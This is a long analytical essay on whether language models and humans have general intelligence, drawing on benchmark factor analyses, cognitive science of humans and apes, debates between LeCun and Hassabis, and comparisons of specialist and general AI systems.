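The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, relying on the strong correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is, and it gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one benchmark therefore predicts its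 scores in other categories almost as well as its scores in the same category.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also looked for what the single number leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance in scores, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. Another component, only borderline significant, separated models good at operating software on their own from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on it, hence the name "Claudiness".

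*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a similar result for many more tests, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two numbers for each model are enough to predict scores that the researchers had hidden. One number orders models from weak to strong. The other separates coding and work on long texts from competition mathematics and online research, and has little to do with strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the newer GPT-5.5 on it.

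Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "massively multidimensional", and summarizing models' scores on 133 benchmarks could easily have taken dozens of numbers. The evidence is against their view for language models on the tests that people currently give them. It would be a different matter if the tests covered the whole range of goals and environments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind.

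### Time, size and money

A strong general factor could appear because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher on benchmarks that cover long periods, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. To correct for this, Krakauer estimated the trend in each benchmark's scores over time and compared models only by how far they scored above or below it. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

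Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as companies specialise. On his five benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for the drop. He also found hints of another factor among the newest models, but he had only four of them and says the evidence can't confirm it.

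Krakauer's claim that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills is weaker. After subtracting the factor from the scores, he found negative correlations between seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even if no skill harmed another. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average mark from that pupil's marks in five subjects, the remainders must add up to zero, so a pupil who is above that average in some subjects has to be below it in others. With five tests that count about equally, as Krakauer's do, the average correlation between the remainders should be close to −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding.

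Kearns suspects that the dominant factor mainly reflects a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Allowing for size reduced the average correlation between the puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and assumed a curved relationship between ability and score, because scores level off near 0% and 100%. The dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Leaving size out but keeping the curve gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Whether there is one large factor or two therefore depends on how researchers convert the scores much more than on size.

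Size isn't really a rival to general ability as an explanation, because if adding parameters makes a model better at almost everything, that is a reason to believe in a general ability that grows with size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, with most of the gains among smaller models, so size leaves much of the factor unexplained.

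Developers' spending is a more serious rival explanation. Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise all its skills together. In the "contingent" world, every skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, a car's price predicts the quality of its brakes because the maker spent more on every part. Krakauer adds that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. Psychologists rarely face either problem when they test people.

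Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every skill improved together. But such training might itself improve other skills, so the spending isn't conclusive. In a contingent world, models would keep improving across the board only as long as companies could afford to work on every skill.

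A single general ability would be easier to test for in machines than in people. A developer could make copies of one model, train each on a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. If a copy trained only on legal reasoning also improved at chemistry and route planning, and training on any other skill had similarly broad effects, that would favour a single scale that reflects a real ability. If each copy improved only at the skill it had practised, that would count against such a scale, even if the benchmark scores of commercial models kept rising together.

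Epoch proposes another test, which is to check whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on a benchmark for something unusual. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. The secret games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to being such a benchmark, but developers can train on similar games. Many such tests, chosen by people who didn't know how any model would do, would be more convincing. If abilities reduce to a single scale, the general ranking should mostly hold on all of them.

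### Putting people and machines on the same scale

A scale that works for language models may not work for people. One scale can cover both only if tasks fall in roughly the same order of difficulty for both. Otherwise, how people rank against models will depend on which tasks the researcher picks.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that a puzzle format that is easier for people can be harder for models. They used puzzles like Raven's matrices, presented either as pictures or as strings of characters. Nine people tried each character version and got about 44% right, compared with the 81% that earlier researchers had reported for the picture version. The models did better with characters than with pictures.

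The researchers also used a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they know to be empty. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description that only repeated information already in the pictures.

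Only eleven people played the box game. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have closed some of these gaps. The example still shows how Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of the two researchers arises in practice. Neither the picture versions nor the text versions are obviously the wrong basis for a scale, but the picture versions would put people above most of these models, while the text versions would put the best models level with people or higher.

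Even when it is clear which of two models is more capable, it may not be clear by how much. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from how psychologists construct the scale. The spacing of Epoch's index likewise comes from its statistical assumptions. A ranking is enough to show that one model is ahead of another, but not that intelligence has doubled or is growing exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" need something definite to plot against time.

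If a machine did better than people at every task, it would come out ahead on any scale, and the choice of weights would stop mattering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and machines work differently. The history of the ARC puzzles gives some reason to doubt this, because machines have closed each gap that the designers found. But those gaps were all in on-screen puzzles and games, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples of what machines still do badly include handling objects skillfully and making sense of everyday scenes.

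## Whether human thought is more than analysis and evolved bodily skill

The advantages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep are mostly in things people do without trying. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the sight and movement of a one-year-old. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines and often the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has made animals very good at seeing and moving because they have been doing both for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and make many mistakes.

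LeCun therefore sees people as having skills that evolved because they helped people survive, such as walking, seeing and handling objects, and presumably getting on with others. People also attempt analytical tasks, but do them poorly. In his *Daedalus* interview with Manyika, LeCun recalls that mathematicians once made careers of filling in tables of logarithms, and that people in science fiction tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers now do both. Goldfeder and colleagues add that some of people's mental shortcuts made sense for their ancestors but cause errors in modern settings. If people have only these two kinds of ability, they are specialists who also do some analysis badly.

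Goldfeder and colleagues say the paradox "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality". It does show that the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. But cats also have highly evolved eyes and legs, and they can't play chess. People can learn chess, slowly and imperfectly, although evolution never prepared them for it, which is what one would expect if they had some general ability to learn.

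The paradox also partly reflects which tasks programmers could write rules for. Recognising a face and following a conversation used to be standard examples of tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines. Programmers could write rules for draughts but not for recognising a face, and machines caught up when they began to learn from examples.

### How badly people play chess

According to The Decoder, LeCun said on the podcast, "Chess. We suck." He blamed the speed and memory needed to explore a tree of possible moves. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. That gives 35<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5 million, sequences after two moves by each side, and about 1.8 billion after three. LeCun says people lack the memory to search the tree breadth-first, which means storing every position at one depth before looking a move further ahead.

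He is right that people can't do this, but strong chess programs don't do it either. They mostly follow one line of play at a time, which takes much less memory, and rely on speed. People make up for their slowness by recognising patterns. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Years of practice had taught the master to recognise familiar groups of pieces, much as most people learn to recognise faces. Human chess therefore draws heavily on an evolved kind of skill, applied to something new.

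Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen is not "objectively good" at chess, only good by human standards. Chess has a fairly objective standard, though, because players win and lose games. The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, predicts a player's average score per game from the difference in ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

Here D is the opponent's lead in rating points, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882 and the best programs are at roughly 3600, a gap of about 720 points, so the formula gives him about 1.6 points from 100 games. A casual player rated 1000 would get about one point from 50,000 games against Carlsen. These figures are rough, because programs and humans are rated on separate lists and the formula is unreliable for such large gaps. Still, Carlsen is much closer to the best program than to a casual player.

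A narrower version of LeCun's complaint holds, because people can't reach the highest level at chess. Nobody expects any amount of training to close the last 700 points, and a $30 gadget, to use his example, can beat most people. But people can still improve a great deal at chess, a game that has nothing to do with survival.

### Inventing the game

Hassabis answered that it is "incredible" what Carlsen and the rest of us can do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move, so he may not play optimally. But he was amazed that people had invented chess and the rest of modern civilisation, "from science to 747s".

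Inventing a game doesn't fit easily into either of LeCun's categories. Evolution can't have tuned people for it directly, since they had no board games for most of their history. It also differs from finding the best move, because a player already has the rules and knows what counts as winning, while the inventor has to choose both and then judge whether the game is worth playing. Scientific explanation is similar, because part of the work is deciding what to describe.

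LeCun describes this well himself. He tells Manyika that for centuries astronomers could predict the movements of the planets, but needed complicated rules because some planets appear to go backwards for a while. Once they saw the Earth as another planet going round the Sun, they could easily explain the backward motion as the Earth overtaking those planets. The law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature is similar, because it ignores the individual molecules. LeCun says that finding what is useful for prediction and leaving out the rest is at the root of science and, he would argue, of intelligence.

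People have done this for planets, gases, cells and economies. If it is the root of intelligence, then by LeCun's own account people have applied the most important part of intelligence to subjects that had no bearing on their ancestors' survival. That is much closer to Hassabis's view than LeCun's remarks about chess suggest.

LeCun could reply that people only succeed where a simple description exists. He mentions piles of sand, living cells, and two sheets of carbon that become superconducting when one lies at an angle of 1.1 degrees to the other. Their behaviour comes from huge numbers of parts acting together, and nobody can usefully derive it from a few equations. He expects neural networks to predict many such systems directly from data. If they do, that would show a real limit to human explanation. But a limit on the ability to explain wouldn't make that ability a bodily skill or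 a kind of search.

A better objection to Hassabis is that hardly anybody invents a game like chess. Players in India had an ancestor of it by about the seventh century, it reached Europe through Persia and the Arab world, and the queen didn't get her present powers until the late fifteenth century. Similarly, Boeing needed about 50,000 people to produce the first 747. Many people developed chess over centuries, so its invention leaves open how much of the credit belongs to any one brain.

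### Wallace's question

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in 1870 that natural selection gives a species only what it needs (quoted in Pinker, 2010, *The Cognitive Niche*). He thought hunter-gatherers needed a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's, yet had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". He concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution for a special purpose.

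Few scientists accept his conclusion, but the question is fair, since being good at algebra did not help anyone in the Stone Age have more children. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, answers that hunting and gathering was mentally demanding and that people could reuse the abilities it required for other things.

Pinker takes the idea of a "cognitive niche" from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and predators and grazers evolve ways round these defences. People can get round them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. They make traps, remove poisons by soaking or cooking, and drive animals towards an ambush. The prey can respond only by evolving, which is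 much slower.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burned crusts from old termite nests at the entrance to make thick smoke, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. Then they put their ears to the ground and dug where they heard movement. When that failed, one knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo on the first try. Such skills take a long time to learn. In the hunter-gatherer societies that Pinker cites, men ate more than they produced until 18, and their production peaked at 32.

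The second part of the answer is "metaphorical abstraction". People evolved ways of thinking about objects, forces, places and other people's beliefs, and Pinker suggests that they apply these to abstract subjects and combine them. Everyday speech has many traces of this, as when people say that prices rise or that one argument outweighs another. On this view, people do mathematics with abilities that evolved for dealing with things like spears and paths. Pinker says geneticists could in principle test his hypotheses by looking for signs of natural selection in human DNA, which would be better evidence than the neatness of the explanation.

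LeCun and Pinker agree that evolution specialised the human mind, but in Pinker's account it specialised people for the cognitive niche, which is the opportunity that any environment offers to a creature that can work out how things there cause one another. That niche isn't tied to a particular climate, habitat or set of foods, so filling it requires a fairly general ability. A mind can therefore be both specialised by evolution and general, unless "general" has to mean good at everything.

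### What one person can work out alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, at least in planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. But they argue that people can live almost anywhere because they are unusually good at learning from one another, not because they are cleverer. They say nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat.

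They illustrate this with the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. A hunter needed clothes of autumn caribou skin, whose hairs trap air. The seamstress needed bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, and for boots she needed a double stitch that kept out water. Because there were no trees, the family burned seal fat in a lamp, which someone had to carve from soapstone and fit with a moss wick that needed tending. The Inuit had little wood suitable for a powerful bow, so they made short, curved bows and lashed sinew to the back. These are only a few of the things a family needed to know.

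Boyd and colleagues treat Sir John Franklin's expedition as a natural experiment. In 1845 Franklin left Britain to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the crew tried to walk out, but they all died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he completed the passage.

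The comparison is imperfect. Franklin's expedition had 129 men and Amundsen's had seven, and an island where a few skilled families can live may not feed 129 people, whatever they know. Franklin's men also had scurvy, and possibly lead poisoning from their tinned food.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because the comparison is between the same people at different times. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The community lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. It remembered these tools but couldn't make them again, and its population shrank for about forty years. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. They had not reinvented the kayak in forty years of needing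 it and knowing it could be made, but they soon learned to make one from people who knew how.

This changes what the 747 is evidence for. Inventing and learning what others have invented are different abilities, and the second seems far more widespread. Much of the generality Hassabis admires belongs to groups that pass on what they know, and any one person draws on only a small part of it. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to this point when they distinguish the abilities of an educated individual from those of humanity as a whole, but they consider it the same error to call either set "general".

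A group's general ability also depends on what its individual members can learn. A child born to Netsilik parents and adopted by a family in Oslo would have grown up to speak Norwegian and do algebra, and a Norwegian child adopted by a Netsilik family would have learned to hunt seals. Newborns can't know which society they will join, so each must be able to learn the skills of any. This is good evidence that individuals have general ability too, in the form of an ability to learn from others.

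### Children and apes

If people are specialised for learning from others, small children should differ from apes mainly in social skills, before school has had much effect. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as the experimenter moved the cups hiding it, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying how a person opened a tube.

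On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and both kinds of ape about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people don't simply have more general intelligence than apes, since that should have raised the children's scores on both kinds of task. They proposed that people have special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills later make them better at everything else.

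The study was unusually large for research on apes, but there are two reasons for caution. The experimenters were human, so on the social tasks only the children were dealing with their own species. The tasks may also be too easy to reveal real differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Chimpanzees have much larger brains than baboons. If the tests don't detect whatever difference that makes, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that they understand the physical world equally well.

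Researchers disagree about where the skill for culture comes from. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, other species have most of the abilities once thought unique to people, to a lesser degree. It proposes that the human versions grew stronger because foragers depended on passing on what they knew. Advanced abilities would then be both a cause and a result of culture. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* makes a stronger claim, that only small changes to an ape's social tolerance, self-control, attention and working memory were needed to start the process. People then built surroundings full of organised information, and growing up in them produced abilities such as reading and mathematics. This is another answer to Wallace, since evolution didn't have to supply a brain ready for philosophy if schooling provides much of that ability.

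Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis about infancy by the psychologist Christian Kliesch. Young chimpanzees can soon move about and explore. Human babies are mentally advanced but can barely move, so they spend much of their first year watching the people who look after them. Kliesch suggests that this gives people a lasting habit of learning through others. If so, one of the most general human abilities comes partly from a lack of bodily skill, which poses a problem for the view that intelligence grows mainly out of acting on the world.

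### What tests of analysis leave out

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued since the 1980s that conventional intelligence tests measure only one of three abilities. *Analytical* ability is for comparing, judging and solving problems set by someone else. *Creative* ability is for coming up with ideas and dealing with novelty. *Practical* ability is for handling everyday situations, including by changing them. LeCun's analytical tasks belong to the first, and some of the evolved skills he describes are practical, but his account doesn't include creative ability.

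One study that Sternberg often cites followed five children who sold fruit and snacks on the streets of Recife, in Brazil. When researchers posing as customers asked them questions such as what several coconuts would cost, the children got 98% of the sums right. They got only 37% right when the researchers gave them similar arithmetic on paper. On a school test, these children would have seemed unable to do sums that they did correctly all day. In a Kenyan village, Sternberg and colleagues found that children who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on tests of English and vocabulary.

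Other psychologists have severely criticised Sternberg's evidence. In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's test and found that scores for the three abilities were closely related to one another and to IQ scores, as they would be if the test mainly measured g. Linda Gottfredson argued in the same year that the case for a separate practical intelligence rested on a few small studies of people in particular jobs and ignored much evidence that g predicts success at work. The Brazilian and Kenyan results may also reflect how children spent their time, since selling coconuts or learning about herbs takes time away from school.

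The critics are probably right that there aren't three separate abilities, but that doesn't support LeCun's division. If creative and analytical scores rise together, the most likely reason is that people use the same ability to analyze and to invent. Human analysis would then be quite different from searching a tree of chess moves, and doing badly at tree search would be little evidence of being bad at analysis. The statistics also don't refute Sternberg's complaint about test content. A test made up of problems with one right answer can't measure how well someone finds a problem worth solving.

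### Cats, drivers and Stephen Hawking

The argument so far has been about whether LeCun undervalues abstract thought, but he thinks his opponents undervalue physical thought. In India in February 2026, he said that no robot could yet match a cat's basic physical understanding and control, according to Hindustan Times. He also often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. He repeated these examples in July 2026 in an exchange with Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the No Free Lunch paper with Goldblum.

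His explanation is that animals and people have a *world model*, which lets them predict what an action would do in the current situation, and so plan. He tells Manyika that babies begin to understand gravity at around eight months, when many drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall. A ten-month-old is fascinated by a floating helium balloon because it doesn't fall as other things do.

He thinks language models can't get this from text. He calculates that a child takes in roughly as much data through the eyes in four years as the public text on the internet contains, about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The figures are reasonable. Four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, so the child would need to receive about 1.7 million bytes a second, a little less than one byte a second for each of the two million nerve fibres leading from the eyes.

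But counting bytes is a poor way to measure what someone learns. A child staring at the ceiling receives as many as one watching a carpenter. A child born blind receives almost none through the eyes, yet still learns to talk, reason, and find and use objects. Touch, hearing and movement must supply enough data for this, and probably much less than LeCun's figure.

Cars can now drive themselves, but LeCun's example of the teenage driver is about how much practice it takes to learn. By mid-2025 the cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A teenager who learns in twenty hours at 30 miles an hour has driven 600 miles. In Chollet's terms, the teenager also brings seventeen years of earlier experience, including thousands of journeys as a passenger and the knowledge that a child may follow a ball into the road. LeCun would agree,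 since he thinks a good model of the world makes new skills quick to learn.

Our ancestors never drove, so driving is outside the range of tasks that, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, evolution prepared people for. Yet most adults can learn it within a few weeks. LeCun can reply that driving relies on older skills such as judging distance and avoiding collisions. That is true, but on Pinker's account mathematics relies on older skills in a similar way. If such tasks count as within the range, it is hard to say in advance which tasks lie outside it.

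A cat has most of the physical abilities on LeCun's list and is better than people at several of them. If people had only evolved bodily skill and weak analysis, they would differ from cats mainly in being able to do arithmetic and being less agile. But people can also explain, invent and build on what earlier generations knew, which cats can't.

Robots have meanwhile become better at working in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in a sink and made beds, though it often made mistakes. The robot did chores no cat could do, but it couldn't have caught a moth or jumped onto a narrow shelf. LeCun's claim about cats is therefore hard to test without a list of what a cat can do, and any assessment should be dated because robotics changes quickly.

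Chen and colleagues, who think language models already have general intelligence, consider all this irrelevant. As Johnson reports, they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to argue that intelligence doesn't require the ability to move. They add that people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, yet nobody considers people less intelligent for that. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, citing a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that asks whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. They say the test shows that language alone isn't enough for intelligence.

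Chen and colleagues are right that passing Wozniak's test can't be a requirement for general intelligence, because Hawking couldn't have passed it for most of his life. But Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness. By then he had learned to walk, spent a childhood dropping things and opening doors, and steered a college rowing boat at Oxford. His case shows that a mind can keep its intelligence after the body stops moving, whereas LeCun is mainly concerned with how a mind acquires it.

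People with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, would be a better example. Some never crawl or walk, yet they typically learn to speak and reason as well as other children. So a child can develop general intelligence while doing very little with its own limbs. But these children still spend years seeing, hearing and feeling the physical world, and they can ask someone else to pick up the cup. A model trained only on text has just the descriptions that people with bodies have written. Testing how well it predicts what will happen in ordinary physical situations that nobody has written about would give better evidence on LeCun's claim than any human case.

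## Whether one machine could do everything humans do better

LeCun doubts that training on text will produce human-level intelligence, but he expects machines to reach it and go further. While he was still at Meta, he wrote that AI systems would one day be more intelligent than people "in all the domains that humans can handle (and more)", according to The Decoder. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that he said again at the February 2026 summit in India that this "will happen at some point", though he was more interested in machines that amplify what people can do. Hassabis expects much the same, but sooner. Both men disagree with the few writers who think it can't happen.

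### Arguments that it is impossible

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that one machine could do everything better than humans. They accept that computers will go on beating people at well-defined tasks. But they argue that human intelligence is the activity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in constant exchange with their surroundings, while whatever runs on a computer is a mathematical model. Mathematics works well on systems whose parts and laws stay the same, such as the planets, but the brain keeps changing and never returns to an earlier state. They conclude that nobody can write a model good enough to do what a brain does.

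The weak step is from "nobody can model the brain" to "nobody can build a machine that does what people do". AlphaZero plays better chess than anyone alive without modelling anyone's brain. Weather programs can produce realistic weather even though they can't tell whether it will rain in Lyon on a particular afternoon three months from now. Similarly, a machine that talks well only has to say something a sensible person might say, without predicting what a particular person would say next.

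Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program that learns from examples learns from the past, and conversation and social life keep producing situations unlike past ones, so no collection of examples is good enough. They therefore predicted that machines would not master human language. That prediction now looks wrong, although they could fairly say that fooling a judge for five minutes isn't mastery. But people also learn from the past. If they cope with new situations because they keep learning, a machine would need to keep learning too. Today's systems are bad at that, but this looks like an engineering problem rather than a mathematical limit.

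Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher of science, reached the same conclusion by another route in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he argues that much human knowledge is tacit. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, so she can't give a programmer the rules. Fjelland acknowledges that neural networks learn without anyone stating rules, and that AlphaGo acquired something like tacit skill, but Go is a small, closed world. He argues that people learn cause and effect by growing up among other people and acting on things, and that computers can't learn this way because they are not in the world.

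LeCun would agree with much of this. But the objection is to how people have trained machines so far, and it doesn't rule out giving a machine a body and letting it act for years. Fjelland could argue that a robot living among people still wouldn't belong to their culture. That might well matter to whether it understood shame or ambition, but it is much less clear why it would stop a machine from doing an accountant's job better than a human accountant.

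### What "everything humans do" includes

The claim that a machine can do everything in a hospital better than the staff could mean 24 different things (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), depending on four choices. The machine might be a single system, or a collection in which one program reads scans, another plans the rota and a robot lifts patients. It might be able to do the work on arrival, or only to learn it, as a new nurse does. The claim might cover just the thinking and talking, or the washing and stitching too. And the machine might have to beat a typical member of staff at each job, the best person in the world at each job, or the hospital as a whole, which does things that nobody in it could do alone.

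Some standards are far harder to meet than others. A collection of programs that did desk work as well as a typical employee would meet the easiest, while no human could meet those that require beating the best person at every job. The institutional standard is the hardest to judge. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said earlier in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but also that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were "0%", according to R&D World. Software is easy to copy, so a machine as good as one engineer could quickly be copied to staff a whole department. But the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be poor at checking one another's work, which is much of what an institution is for.

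Some tasks also require being a person, so no machine could do them, however able. Examples are winning the women's marathon, being somebody's grandmother and apologising for something one has done. A program may write a better apology than most people could, but an apology is worth little unless it comes from whoever did the harm. People still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, although a program on a phone can beat him.

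If these tasks count, no machine could do everything that humans do, and SAI would also be impossible, because Goldfeder and colleagues define it to cover *any* task people can do. That is too easy a way to refute the idea, so it makes sense to leave such tasks out when the subject is ability. They matter more when the subject is jobs. Part of what a nurse or a priest does may be valuable because a person does it, and how large that part is depends on patients and congregations, who may change their minds.

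### Whether specialists win

Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to surpass people, but with different machines for different jobs, so that one AI folds proteins and another folds laundry. They argue that, because resources are limited, a system that concentrates on one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. They compare this with biology, where an organism suited to many habitats never has the ideal traits for any one of them.

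In machine learning, the main mechanism behind this argument is *negative transfer*. When a model uses the same parameters for two tasks, adjusting them to reduce errors on one can increase errors on the other. If the tasks have something in common, training on one can instead improve performance on the other.

A toy model with a single parameter shows both effects. Suppose tasks A and B each have an ideal setting for the parameter, and the two settings are a distance d apart. Training supplies n noisy readings of each ideal setting, and the noise in each reading has a variance of 1. A specialist averages the n readings for its own task, so its expected squared error is 1/n. A generalist has to use one setting for both tasks, so it averages all 2n readings. The noise then contributes only 1/(2n), but the average aims at the midpoint between the two ideal settings, which is off by d/2 for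 each task. Its expected squared error is therefore

1/(2n) + d²/4

| Distance between ideal settings (d) | Readings per task (n) | Specialist's error | Generalist's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

A machine trained on many tasks does better than a specialist when the tasks are alike and examples are scarce, but worse when the tasks differ or the specialist has enough examples of its own task. Protein folding suits a specialist because biologists had already worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins and a program's answer is easy to score. There is no such archive for folding laundry, so a robot that does it should benefit from what it has learned about cloth, hands and rooms from other tasks.

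Real models have billions of parameters and needn't use one setting for everything. Many use *routing*. In the Switch Transformer, a Google design that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, some layers contain many alternative blocks called experts, and a small router sends each word or piece of a word to one of them. All words share the other layers. In terms of the toy model, the network can keep one setting for A and another for B while sharing whatever the two tasks have in common.

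Goldfeder and colleagues take routing as evidence that uniform generality doesn't work. But the experts don't divide the work by profession. When Google researchers examined a similar model in 2022, they found experts that had specialised in punctuation, in verbs or in proper names. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", which concedes most of the case for a single general machine. A system with a part for proteins, a part for laundry and a large shared store of knowledge is still one machine for its owner's purposes, just as someone with separate brain areas for sight and speech is still one person.

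AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is still the best evidence in favour of specialized systems. In a blind competition in 2020, it came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods on most proteins, and no general system of the time could do anything like it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls its successor AlphaFold 3 his favourite AI ever built and "about as specialized as you can get", as quoted in R&D World. Yet AlphaFold 3 is more general than the version before it, because it also handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. DeepMind's 2024 paper reports that it beat many earlier tools built for just one of these.

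Competitive programming gives a closer comparison, because one company built both kinds of system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's general model o1 with extra training in programming. Engineers also designed a procedure for it to write many programs for each problem, test them and choose which to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. The later model o3, without any such hand-designed procedure, scored about 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

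A specialist built from a general model can lose its lead as soon as the next general model appears. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates people much as chess federations do, o1 was rated 1673 and o1-ioi, with its special procedure, was rated 2214. Then o3 reached 2724 without that procedure. Specialising still gained 541 points over o1, and a specialised o3 might have done better than 2724.

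AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad followed a similar course. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. Google had given its general model extra training in mathematics.

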